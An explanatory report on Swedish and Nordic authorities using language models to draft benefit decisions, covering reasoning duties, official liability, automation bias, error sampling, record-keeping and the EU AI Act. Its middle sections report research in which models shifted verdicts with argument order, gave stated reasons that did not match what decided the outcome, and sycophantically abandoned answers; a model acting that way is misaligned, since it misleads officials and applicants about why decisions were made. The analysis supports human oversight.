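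JO had a good general impression of Pajala's casework, but the inspectors found that social assistance files involving children regularly lacked an assessment of the child's best interests. In one file, the text under the heading for that assessment covered only where the children wanted to live. In a disability case, the committee wrote that it had considered the child's perspective because the boy had met a social worker during a home visit.

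That sentence looks specific to the boy because it contains a name, a date and a true event, but it does not show what the committee thought would be best for him, or why. JO wrote that bare assertions were obviously unacceptable. The committee had to show its reasoning so that the family could understand the decision and a court or supervisory authority could examine it.

Pajala's representatives told JO that they were unsure how to make these assessments and how to word them. A language model would solve the wording problem, but it could hide that officials are unsure how to make the assessments. At present, an empty heading or an odd sentence reveals that nobody has made the assessment. A model can fill the same space with a sensible paragraph about stability, health and the child's need for sleep, which would make it much harder for an inspector to tell that no official had thought about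 it.

Older systems fail more visibly. According to JO's decision of 25 June 2026, a man gave JO a decision from the Swedish Public Employment Service in which the only reasons were the words "Skickas separat" ("sent separately"), which nobody could mistake for an assessment.

### Reasons for an outcome already chosen

The official in the example had decided before she asked for a draft. That order is fine, since people have to reach a conclusion before they can explain it. The problem is that a language model can write good reasons for either conclusion.

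In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) took 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They had four models act as advocates and write the most convincing arguments they could for each side. This produced 1,200 arguments, half for each side. Some were weaker than others, but the models could argue both ways in every case.

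A persuasive draft refusal is therefore very weak evidence that refusing is right. Before she decides, the official could also ask the model for the best case for granting the application. If the model's answer includes the fact that wet sheets would have to wait up to three days between laundry evenings, she can consider that in her decision.

### How easily models change their answers

Suttle and Lillis also tested how models decide cases. In 24,000 trials across 20 combinations of models and settings, they gave a model the facts of a case and one argument from each side, then asked which party should win. They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would have won about half the time if only the merits had mattered.

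The stronger advocate typically won between 58 and 71 percent of the time, depending on which model was judging. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time. Some of this effect came from better legal content, and a judge should respond to good arguments. But the results suggest that an applicant who writes well, or has help from a good model, could do better than an applicant with the same facts who writes poor Swedish.

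Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58 percent of trials. Some of these reversals are due to chance, because the models did not always repeat their answers even when given no arguments. Chance alone could explain the lowest rate, which was Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a larger allowance for reasoning was much steadier, giving its usual answer 97 percent of the time without arguments. That much variation would explain reversals in about 6 percent of trials, but the winner changed in 18 percent.

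The experiment used deliberately hard cases, and newer models have replaced most of the models it tested. Answers should be more consistent when an application clearly meets the conditions. Decisions about what is reasonable for a particular family are closer to the cases in the experiment, because competent officials may disagree about them.

### Do a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer?

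Where the order of the arguments determined the winner, the stated reasons were incomplete at best, however well they fitted the outcome, since a legal opinion is unlikely to say that one party won because its argument came first. The researchers also noticed that a model occasionally named one party as the winner after reasoning in favour of the other, though they did not count how often.

An official would probably notice if a draft argued for approval but ended in a refusal, but she cannot tell from the draft that the model would have proposed approval if the nurse's certificate had come before the landlord's information in the file. The authority can check for this by rerunning the file with the documents in a different order. If the proposed outcome changes, the official should disregard it and make the assessment herself.

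Asking the model to reconsider is a poor substitute for that check. In another experiment, Suttle and Lillis first had each model decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11 percent of trials when the prompt included the argument but not its first answer, and in 55 percent when the prompt included both. The researchers connect this with sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user. GPT-5.1 changed its answer less often when the prompt included its first answer.

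This matters for tools like Sundsvall's, which let the official comment on a heading and get a new version. If she writes that the laundry room seems sufficient and the new version contains the same conclusion, it is restating her own opinion in better prose and doesn't amount to a second opinion.

### Models and judges on the same appeal

Models do not always compare badly with people. In *Judge AI*, GPT-4o and the 31 judges decided a war crimes appeal that came in four versions. The defendant either was remorseful and had worked for reconciliation after the war or had mocked the tribunal, and the precedent supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it.

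The defendant's attitude was legally irrelevant, but it swayed the judges, who also gave the precedent less weight than the law required. GPT-4o followed the precedent and was not swayed by sympathy, much like law students in another round of the experiment. Tests with other models largely confirmed the result.

This result is encouraging for rules with a fixed limit. An official should not grant a benefit to someone over the income ceiling because he wrote a polite letter. It is less clear what the result means for the washing machine case, where the law tells the official to consider the family's circumstances. The boy's condition may arouse sympathy, but it is also a relevant fact. The experiment tested whether the model could ignore irrelevant details, so it does not show whether the model would give the boy's condition the right weight.

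### The objection that people also write their reasons afterwards

The strongest objection to demanding true reasons from a machine draft is that people don't always give them either. The judges left sympathy out of their written explanations. A caseworker may also dislike an applicant, decide to refuse and only then look for a provision to support the refusal. If a letter has to record everything that caused the outcome, many letters written entirely by people would not meet the requirement.

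The objection is right about the causes of a decision, but the law does not require officials to state those causes, as the Danish study that blind-tested drafts points out. This does not mean that any plausible ground will do. The official in the example knows that she refused because of the laundry room. She may not know that she was tired or that the mother's tone annoyed her, but she can still tell that the paragraph about the phone does not give her reason.

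Another reply depends less on what people know about themselves. When an authority gives reasons, it reports how it reached a decision and also commits itself to a position that others can hold it to. Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning* that courts and agencies that use AI must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions, though AI can make this harder. In *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) similarly say that the duty to give reasons lets the person understand and contest the decision, and makes the institution responsible if it has reasoned badly.

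The washing machine example shows the practical effect of such a commitment. Suppose the landlord closes the laundry room for renovation in January. If the letter gave the laundry room as the reason, the mother can apply again, and the committee will find it hard to refuse. If the letter gave the phone as the reason, the closure doesn't affect that reason. Another family with a similar child and laundry room can also cite the first decision and ask for equal treatment. A court can examine whether three evenings are enough.

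A model cannot take on such a commitment. It will not be there when the mother calls, and a new version may give a different answer. The authority has to stand by the text, starting in practice with the official who signs it.

### What the signer has to be able to say

The ground an authority gives must be true, as well as one the authority is prepared to stand by. An official could sign the draft about the phone, defend it on appeal and treat the next applicant with a new phone in the same way. The letter would still be false if the phone had not decided the case, and section 32 requires the authority to state the circumstances that did.

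The signer can test this by asking of each fact in the draft, "If this fact were different, would I still refuse?" The official would have refused even if the mother had never bought a phone, but would have granted the application if there had been no laundry room, so the reasons should include the laundry room and leave out the phone. If a decision rests on two grounds, each sufficient alone, the letter should set out both. The test catches a ground that the model has supplied, but not a bias that the official does not recognise in herself.

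A draft may also change the official's mind. She might have overlooked the phone until she read the draft, and then come to think that it matters. This is legitimate only if she actually reconsiders the case, including whether the law allows her to count the purchase against the mother. She should also ask the mother about it, because the mother could not have guessed that a phone she bought in August would decide an October application for a washing machine. The hearing rule may not strictly require her to ask, since the bank statements came from the mother herself.

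Officials can keep to the real ground for a decision much more easily if they write it down before the model drafts anything. Two sentences are enough, such as "The laundry room is available three evenings a week. With spare sheets, this meets the boy's need." The model can then put the decision into clear language without having to supply a reason for it. Whether officials under time pressure read drafts carefully enough depends largely on how the authority organises the work.

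### From file to letter

Using a model does not change the steps Swedish law requires in the case of the housing applicant at the beginning or the mother here. Some of the precautions below go further than the wording of the law, but an official who skips one will find it hard to show that she has met the requirement beside it.

| Step | Legal requirement | What it means with a language model |
|---|---|---|
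| Investigate | Find out as much as the nature of the case requires | Compare any summary with the file, and look for facts in the applicant's favour |
| Keep notes | Record measures and important facts without unreasonable delay | Correct a transcript while the conversation is fresh, and note any machine advice that mattered |
| Hear the applicant | Show her the material that matters to the decision | Include material that the model found outside the file |
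| Decide | Apply the rule and use the discretion it gives | Write down the decisive ground before asking for a draft |
| Give reasons | State the provisions and the decisive circumstances | Open every source, remove grounds that did not decide the case, and answer her objection |
| Notify | Send her the full decision and explain how to appeal | Keep the exact letter she received |

The requirement on notes comes from the rules for social services, which JO set out in the Pajala report. Notes need not record every detail, but they must allow the person to follow how the committee handled her case and a supervisory authority to review that handling from the file. The last precaution, filing the same version that is sent, is worth stating because the employment service filed different versions of some decisions for at least 25 years.

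### What the law leaves open

Swedish law does not clearly require officials to keep the instruction they gave the model or the draft it returned. JO's standard for social services suggests that officials should record at least what influenced the assessment, and the criticism of undocumented advice from doctors supports the same conclusion. But no Swedish court or ombudsman appears to have decided whether a model's advice counts as an important event in a case.

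It is also uncertain whether the public may read the prompts and chat logs. A Norwegian county governor has held that the public access rules cover chat logs, but Sweden has its own rules on when a document becomes official. On 3 September 2026, the Swedish government appointed an inquiry to analyse how public access should apply when authorities use AI (Regeringskansliet, *Tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen analyseras med anledning av ökad användning av AI*, 2026). For now, municipalities may respond differently when an applicant asks for the prompt used to draft her refusal.

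Section 32 does not require the letter to mention that a language model drafted it. The mother can contest the reasons without knowing this if the official has adopted them as her own. Otherwise, knowing it would help the mother, because she would have cause to ask whether anyone had read her reply about the laundry room.

Another open question is what happens when an official signs a refusal without reading the file. Finland's law treats such a decision as automated. Sweden's section 28 permits automated decisions but doesn't define when a signature is too superficial to count. In a municipality, the answer could determine whether the refusal is valid, because a committee must delegate decisions either to a person or to an automated decision function. If Pajala's committee had delegated social assistance decisions only to its officials, and one of them signed whatever the model proposed,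 an applicant could argue that nobody with authority had decided her case.

The constitution's requirement of objectivity means that an authority may base a decision only on relevant circumstances, so the order of the documents in a file must not affect it. Försäkringskassan wrote in March 2026 that it was still preparing guidance on how to meet this requirement when officials use AI tools to apply the law. The agency will have to decide whether an official's own assessment is enough to remove an irrelevant influence on the draft, or whether it must first test the tool for such influences.

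## What it takes to keep a human responsible

An official can remove an irrelevant influence from a machine draft only if she notices it, and her signature does not prove that she did. Someone must sign each decision, and someone must be able to find and correct its mistakes. The law also calls for someone whom a court or an employer can punish. A caseworker who reads the file, decides and writes the letter fills all three roles. Automation can divide these roles among several people or leave some of them unfilled.

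The official signs the refusal of help with the washing machine because the committee has delegated such decisions to her. To correct the false ground about the phone, she also needs time to read the draft, access to the whole file and permission to change the text, none of which delegation gives her. At Försäkringskassan, officials who handled one step of a parental benefit claim had instructions to leave other errors alone, even if they noticed them. In Finland, the person who approved the rules of an automated system can be punished for a decision that nobody signed.

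### Criminal liability and discipline in Sweden

Before 1975, Swedish law treated almost every fault in public office as a crime. According to the government bill *Ett utökat straffrättsligt tjänstemannaansvar* (Regeringen, 2026), a reform that year limited criminal liability to the exercise of public authority and left employers to deal with most other faults. An official who makes a mistake may now face prosecution, discipline or a claim for damages. Under the Tort Liability Act, the authority normally pays the damages, and the employee pays only in exceptional circumstances.

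The main offence is official misconduct. An official commits it if she intentionally or negligently disregards the requirements that apply to her task while exercising public authority. The penalty is a fine or up to two years in prison. The current text, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i brottsbalken* (2026), exempts acts that are minor in view of the official's powers, how closely the task is connected with the exercise of authority, or other circumstances.

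Suppose an official signs a refusal that cites an invented court ruling. A prosecutor would not have to show that she knew the ruling was invented, because negligence is enough, but would have to show which duty she neglected and that the neglect was more than minor. This would be easier if the authority had told staff in writing to open every source before signing. If managers had instead described the tool as reliable and set a target of 40 letters a day, she would have a better defence, although the applicant would have received the same letter.

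Convictions are rare. *Vad är tjänstemannaansvar?* (2025), a guide from Fackförbundet ST, a union for state employees, puts them at 10 to 20 a year, and the penalty is nearly always a fine. Most complaints about state employees go to a disciplinary board at the agency, where employer and union representatives can decide on a warning, a pay deduction or, in some cases, dismissal.

In one of the union's examples, a decision-maker at the Migration Agency granted permanent residence without first checking with the Security Service, despite a marker in the case-handling system instructing staff to do so. A court fined the official. An official who ignores a correct warning leaves clear evidence of neglect, but one who follows a bad draft can point out that her employer supplied the tool. The threat of punishment may therefore encourage officials to agree with the computer even when they have doubts.

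With effect from 1 August 2026, Parliament raised the minimum sentence for gross misconduct from six months to a year and a half and created a new offence, misuse of public position. The new offence covers people in public service who break the law outside the exercise of authority to gain an undue advantage for themselves or someone else, or to disadvantage someone unfairly. Both offences require intent, so neither applies to an official who simply trusts a bad draft.

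Critics expected the reform to make officials more fearful. The Green Party (Miljöpartiet) opposed the new offence as too broad and unclear, and argued that individual caseworkers would bear the burden of inadequate resources and weak controls. Writing as chair of ST in *Flera risker*, Lejon predicted that decisions would slow and officials would keep quiet. Neither gives evidence that this has happened, but silence would be a particular problem with language models, because managers depend on staff to report bad drafts, and an employee who nearly signed one may prefer not to mention it.

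In municipalities, members of the elected council are exempt from liability for misconduct when they act in that role, but members of its committees are not. A prosecutor could in principle charge committee members who delegated decisions to an automated function, though it would be hard to connect their negligence with one wrong refusal. Committee members are not employees, so nobody can discipline them. Municipal staff face discipline under a collective agreement that closely resembles the state rules.

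State agencies must report an employee for prosecution if they reasonably suspect misconduct or a breach of confidentiality. In June 2026, Regeringskansliet's *En skyldighet för kommuner och regioner att anmäla anställda som är misstänkta* (2026) proposed the same duty for municipalities and regions.

### Liability in Finland

Finland's constitution makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of what they do in office. The Penal Code punishes negligent as well as intentional breaches of official duty, unless the breach is minor when considered as a whole. The injured person can also demand that the official be punished, so holding the official responsible does not depend entirely on the employer.

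In the Finnish procedure where one official prepares a report and another decides, both can be liable. If the first has a language model write the report and the second relies on it, both can still be held responsible, but perhaps neither has read the file. Involving a second official adds protection only if that official checks something the first did not.

### Two employees and Google Translate

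In August 2026, the disciplinary board at Försäkringskassan referred two employees to prosecutors. The employees had translated documents with Google Translate without first removing sensitive personal data, which sent the data to Google's servers. Disclosing secret information can carry up to four years in prison, but the agency did not suspect them of intending to breach confidentiality. According to Green, the board's members seemed to agree that the employees had been negligent, which limits the penalty to a fine.

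The employees said they had been under strong pressure to work faster and save money. Thomas Åding, the union's representative on the board, argued that the board should treat the incident as a mistake and consider how heavily the agency had emphasized speed. He felt that the other members listened, but they still voted for a referral, and the union did not formally object. The board then paused its own case. Åding expected a decision on discipline to take another six to twelve months.

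The prosecutors have to consider confidentiality, not whether the translations were correct. An upload is also fairly easy to prove. If the program had left out a "not" in a medical letter and a caseworker had refused a benefit as a result, it would have been much harder to find out what had gone wrong, let alone who was to blame.

The agency was not well prepared to find such errors either. *Bridging language barriers*, a 2026 audit by the Swedish National Audit Office that included Försäkringskassan, found that agencies had no quality assurance for translation or interpretation done by their own staff. The auditors warned that communication problems could lead to decisions on the wrong grounds. Prosecuting the two employees may make their colleagues more careful with personal data, but it will not help anyone notice a mistranslation.

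### How well people catch machine errors

Experiments suggest that reviewers may not reliably notice a wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast images with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

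The task in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), was closer to casework. Business consultants had to combine spreadsheet figures with information from interviews to solve a problem chosen because the language model GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84 percent of those working without the model answered correctly, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those who used it. An official who weighs a bank statement against what an applicant has written faces a similar problem. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and would make fewer such errors, but the remaining errors may be more convincing.

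Better tools can make people less attentive. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI advice of differing quality while they assessed job applications. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. An authority that buys a stronger model therefore cannot assume its staff will keep catching the same share of errors.

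People may defer to advice whether it comes from a person or an algorithm. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. If that holds generally, a junior colleague's draft carries some of the same risk as an automated one. But a colleague drafts far fewer letters, and the official can ask her what she meant.

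The order of work also matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong advice misled participants more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. This supports having the official write down the decisive ground before she asks for a draft. None of these experiments measured how many errors Nordic caseworkers catch in real decision letters, so an authority would have to measure this itself.

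### Forty drafts a day

Suppose an office produces 40 draft decisions a day and two of them (5 percent) contain a material error, meaning an error that could change the outcome or give the applicant a false reason. If the officials catch 60 percent of these errors, they correct an average of 1.2 drafts a day and sign the other 0.8. Over 220 working days, they sign and send out 176 decisions with material errors.

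| Drafts with a material error | Share of errors caught | Wrong decisions per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.8 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.2 |
| 2.5% | 60% | 0.4 |
| 2.5% | 20% | 0.8 |

The last row shows what could happen if the office bought a model that made half as many errors and its officials checked less carefully. If they caught only 20 percent of the errors, applicants would be no better off than before.

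The time officials have for each draft limits how many errors they can catch. If one person signs 40 drafts in an eight-hour day, she has 12 minutes for each, without breaks. That might be enough to check an income figure against a register, but not to read two years of case notes. The authority can give her fewer drafts so that she catches a larger share of the errors, but this reduces the saving that justified the tool.

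A manager who wants to know whether the drafts contain errors can check a random sample before the officials correct them. If 5 percent of the drafts are wrong, the chance that all *n* drafts in a sample are right is 0.95 to the power of *n*, which falls below 5 percent at *n* = 59. The manager therefore has to check 59 drafts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error.

That calculation holds only if the person checking recognises every error. If she catches only 60 percent, as the officials do, she needs 99 drafts. Checking signed letters instead of drafts takes an even larger sample, because the officials have already removed some of the errors. With 0.8 wrong decisions among 40, the error rate is 2 percent, so even a perfect checker needs 149 letters.

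Finding no errors in a sample of 59 drafts suggests that the tool's error rate is probably below 5 percent, which in this office could still mean more than one bad draft a day. The Swedish Transport Agency stopped sampling automated permits because it had never found an error that way, but how much that shows depends on how many permits it had checked and how closely.

Random samples can also miss errors that are concentrated in a small share of cases. If the model mostly fails on files with translated documents, and these make up a tenth of the caseload, a sample of 59 will contain about six of them. The office should check more of those files separately. It could also measure how attentive its officials are by planting errors in practice drafts that never go to an applicant.

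### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The most detailed figures on checks of this kind come from outside the Nordic countries. The UK Home Office uses a tool built on GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews, and all asylum caseworkers have had it since April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that ministry experts checked 0.3 percent of the summaries generated between April and July.

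Open Rights Group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so it is not neutral. But it based its briefing on answers to parliamentary questions, two letters from ministers and six responses to freedom of information requests. The ministry's own pilot found that 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked information, and the ministry removed these from the pilot. Twenty-three percent of the caseworkers were not fully confident in the tool's output.

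The expert group checked 0.3 percent of summaries, or three in every thousand. That could be enough to show that errors exist, since at a 9 percent error rate a random sample of 32 summaries would probably contain at least one. According to Open Rights Group, the sampling found errors at a higher rate than the pilot did. But it could not protect most applicants, because the expert group never saw the rest of the summaries. Those applicants depended on a caseworker comparing the summary with the interview transcript, which takes up much of the time the tool is meant to save.

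The applicants cannot easily help, because the Home Office does not tell them that AI has summarised their case. If a summary leaves out the arrest of a man's brother, he may learn this only from a refusal, if at all. The Home Office has also refused to disclose the instructions given to the model, and Open Rights Group found that the ministry had given contradictory accounts of staff training. In Sweden, section 25 of the Administrative Procedure Act might let an applicant correct such a summary earlier, but only if the authority treats the summary as material it must show her.

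### Doctors' advice that left no record

Försäkringskassan has its own doctors, who advise caseworkers on medical evidence. They never meet the claimant and only analyse information that others have produced. The agency introduced a faster way for caseworkers to ask them questions and at first kept no record of these exchanges. After a complaint to JO, the agency distinguished between "advice", which should take at most a quarter of an hour, and fuller "consultation". Caseworkers who sought advice had to record only that they had done so and which documents they had discussed.

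In November 2026, JO rejected this distinction. Lund reports that JO held that the caseworker should record what was discussed in any exchange about an individual case, however short it was and whatever the agency calls it. During a trial period, 92 percent of the matters involved specific questions about a person, but just under a third led to a consultation. JO concluded that the routines had caused actual gaps in the files.

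The agency had tried other informal arrangements. JO's earlier decision *Försäkringskassan kritiseras för sitt tillvägagångssätt i samband med försäkringsmedicinska gruppkonsultationer* describes group consultations in which caseworkers presented cases orally to a doctor, without names. They asked for a written opinion only if they thought the doctor had added something new. Otherwise they recorded nothing from the consultation.

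Such gaps can harm the claimant directly. JO's *Allvarlig kritik mot Försäkringskassan för att bl.a. ha avslagit en ansökan* describes how Försäkringskassan refused a young man's application for activity compensation after a doctor had advised the agency, without first showing him the doctor's information. According to the complaint, the refusal referred to the doctor's statements but did not explain what they were or who had made them.

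These decisions concern doctors, but officials can use a language model in much the same way. An official might remove the names from a medical certificate, ask a chatbot whether the diagnosis explains the symptoms, and regard the answer as background. A note stating "AI used, certificate reviewed" would be about as informative as the record that JO found inadequate. If the chatbot's answer affected how she read the certificate, the file should include that answer.

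JO or a court can later ask the doctor what she said and why, but asking a model the same question may produce a different answer, especially after an update. It is therefore more important to save the original exchange with the model. This is no reason to save an official's every request to correct her spelling, because those requests do not affect the case.

### What to record from a language-model draft

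Section 27 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority to record information that reaches it other than through a document, if the information may matter to a decision. This clearly covers a phone call from the landlord about the laundry room. It is less clear whether it covers a model's assessment of facts already in the file. Judging by what a reviewer would need, an authority should keep the following for any draft that contributes to the outcome or the reasons:

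| Record | What a reviewer can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Sources supplied to the model, and any it retrieved | Whether the nurse's certificate was missing |
| The prompts and the model version | Whether the official asked for a refusal or for an assessment |
| The unedited draft | Which facts and grounds came from the model |
| The changes and the final letter | What the official corrected, and what the applicant received |
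| The official's own note of the decisive ground, with the time | Whether she had reached a conclusion before she saw the draft |

The prompt matters most when an applicant suspects that the model made the decision. If the official wrote "Write a refusal because the laundry room meets the need", the prompt shows that she supplied both the outcome and the reason. If she wrote "Assess this application", she left both to the model, and the file needs other evidence that she made her own assessment.

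A log of changes is weaker evidence of careful review, because an official may read a good draft carefully and change nothing, or move a comma in a bad one without reading it. A log of many cases can still be informative. If 5 percent of drafts contain a material error, the chance that 100 drafts contain none is less than 1 percent, so an official who has signed 100 unchanged drafts has almost certainly let an error through. Her manager should find out whether she has too little time to review them.

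Software can save most of this automatically, which is much more reliable than asking a busy caseworker to copy prompts into the file. But the records contain sensitive information about applicants, and staff may see a log of every edit as surveillance. An authority therefore has to decide who may read the records and how long it needs them.

National guidance covers some of these questions. *Svar på fråga 2025/26:522 av Malin Östh (V)* (Slottner, 2026), a minister's answer to parliament, describes guidelines for generative AI in public administration that cover information security, ethics and data protection. *Sweden's IMY Issues Innovation-Sandbox Guidance on AI Transcription in Social Services* (pai-platform, 2026) summarises the data protection authority's report on Kalmar's transcription project, which treats human review of the output as non-negotiable. Even when review is required,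 someone still has to set aside time for it and check how many errors the reviewers miss.

### Public access to prompts and drafts

Records that help an applicant contest a decision may also become available to anyone who asks. In Sweden, a document is official if an authority holds it and has either received it or drawn it up. Drafts and working notes generally do not count as official unless the authority archives them, but notes that add facts to a case do. The status of a saved prompt could therefore depend on whether it adds facts to the case or has been archived.

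Another difficulty arises when an official sends a draft to a model on a supplier's servers, because the text may have left the authority and the answer may have arrived from outside. The law has an exception for material handled only for technical processing or storage. In 2024, the Supreme Administrative Court applied it to a document that staff at the National Audit Office were editing together in an external cloud service, and found that the document had not become official when it reached the cloud. But a language model writes new text, which goes further than storing what staff have written.

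In September 2026 the government appointed an inquiry to address these questions. Its terms of reference, Regeringen's *En analys av tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen vid myndigheters användning av artificiell intelligens* (2026), note that no guiding rulings exist on authorities' use of AI and public access. The inquiry will analyse how far material that AI tools generate or store counts as official documents, and whether new technology gives official status to documents that did not have it before. It must report by 15 November 2027.

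The government's main concern is that legal uncertainty could hold back the use of AI. The inquiry's terms of reference do not ask it to propose a duty to keep prompts or drafts. If the inquiry concludes that these are usually official documents, some authorities may save fewer of them. A separate rule on what officials must keep in an applicant's file would prevent this, and secrecy rules could still protect the sensitive parts from outsiders.

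### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates human oversight in more detail than Nordic administrative law does, but its strictest rules apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits and services, or to decide whether to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. They also include systems that help examine asylum applications.

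An exception covers tools that do not materially influence a decision, such as one that performs a narrow procedural task or improves the result of work a person has already completed. If the official has refused the request for the washing machine and written down why, a model that turns her note into clear prose probably falls under the exception. If she gives the model the file and asks what to decide, the exception is much harder to invoke. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

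Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, and disregard or reverse that output. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A caseworker who needs another unit's permission to depart from the system's proposal would probably lack that authority.

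Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they use a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people, they must tell those people. Public bodies generally have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using such a system. Six months may be too short for an appeal that takes a year, so an authority should keep the logs for as long as someone can still contest the decision.

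If an authority changes a general chatbot's intended purpose so that it becomes a high-risk system, for instance by setting it up to assess benefit claims, the Act treats the authority as the provider. The authority is then responsible for the design requirements, including the one on oversight, as well as the deployer's duties.

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation if an authority has based a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear account of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which the *SCHUFA* ruling interprets, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated. The mother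 could therefore learn how a high-risk model had contributed to her refusal, even though section 32 of the Swedish Act does not require the letter to mention the model's contribution.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans, including the one on social scoring, have applied since 2 February 2025. Under the original timetable, the duties on listed high-risk systems and Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026, and public authorities would have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the chapter on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so an authority has to check the starting date of each duty separately.

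Norway is outside the EU and has to incorporate the Act into its own law. In a November opinion piece, *Kommune-Norge bruker høyrisiko KI allerede*, Muller (2026) expects this to happen in 2027. Muller also argues that Norwegian municipalities already use high-risk AI, citing one that had a language model play 200 residents so that staff could discuss local issues with them. That classification is doubtful, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include planning consultations, and its item on democratic processes concerns elections and referendums. Until Norway incorporates the Act, its municipalities can follow the oversight rules voluntarily, but a resident who has been refused a benefit cannot use Article 86 to demand an explanation.
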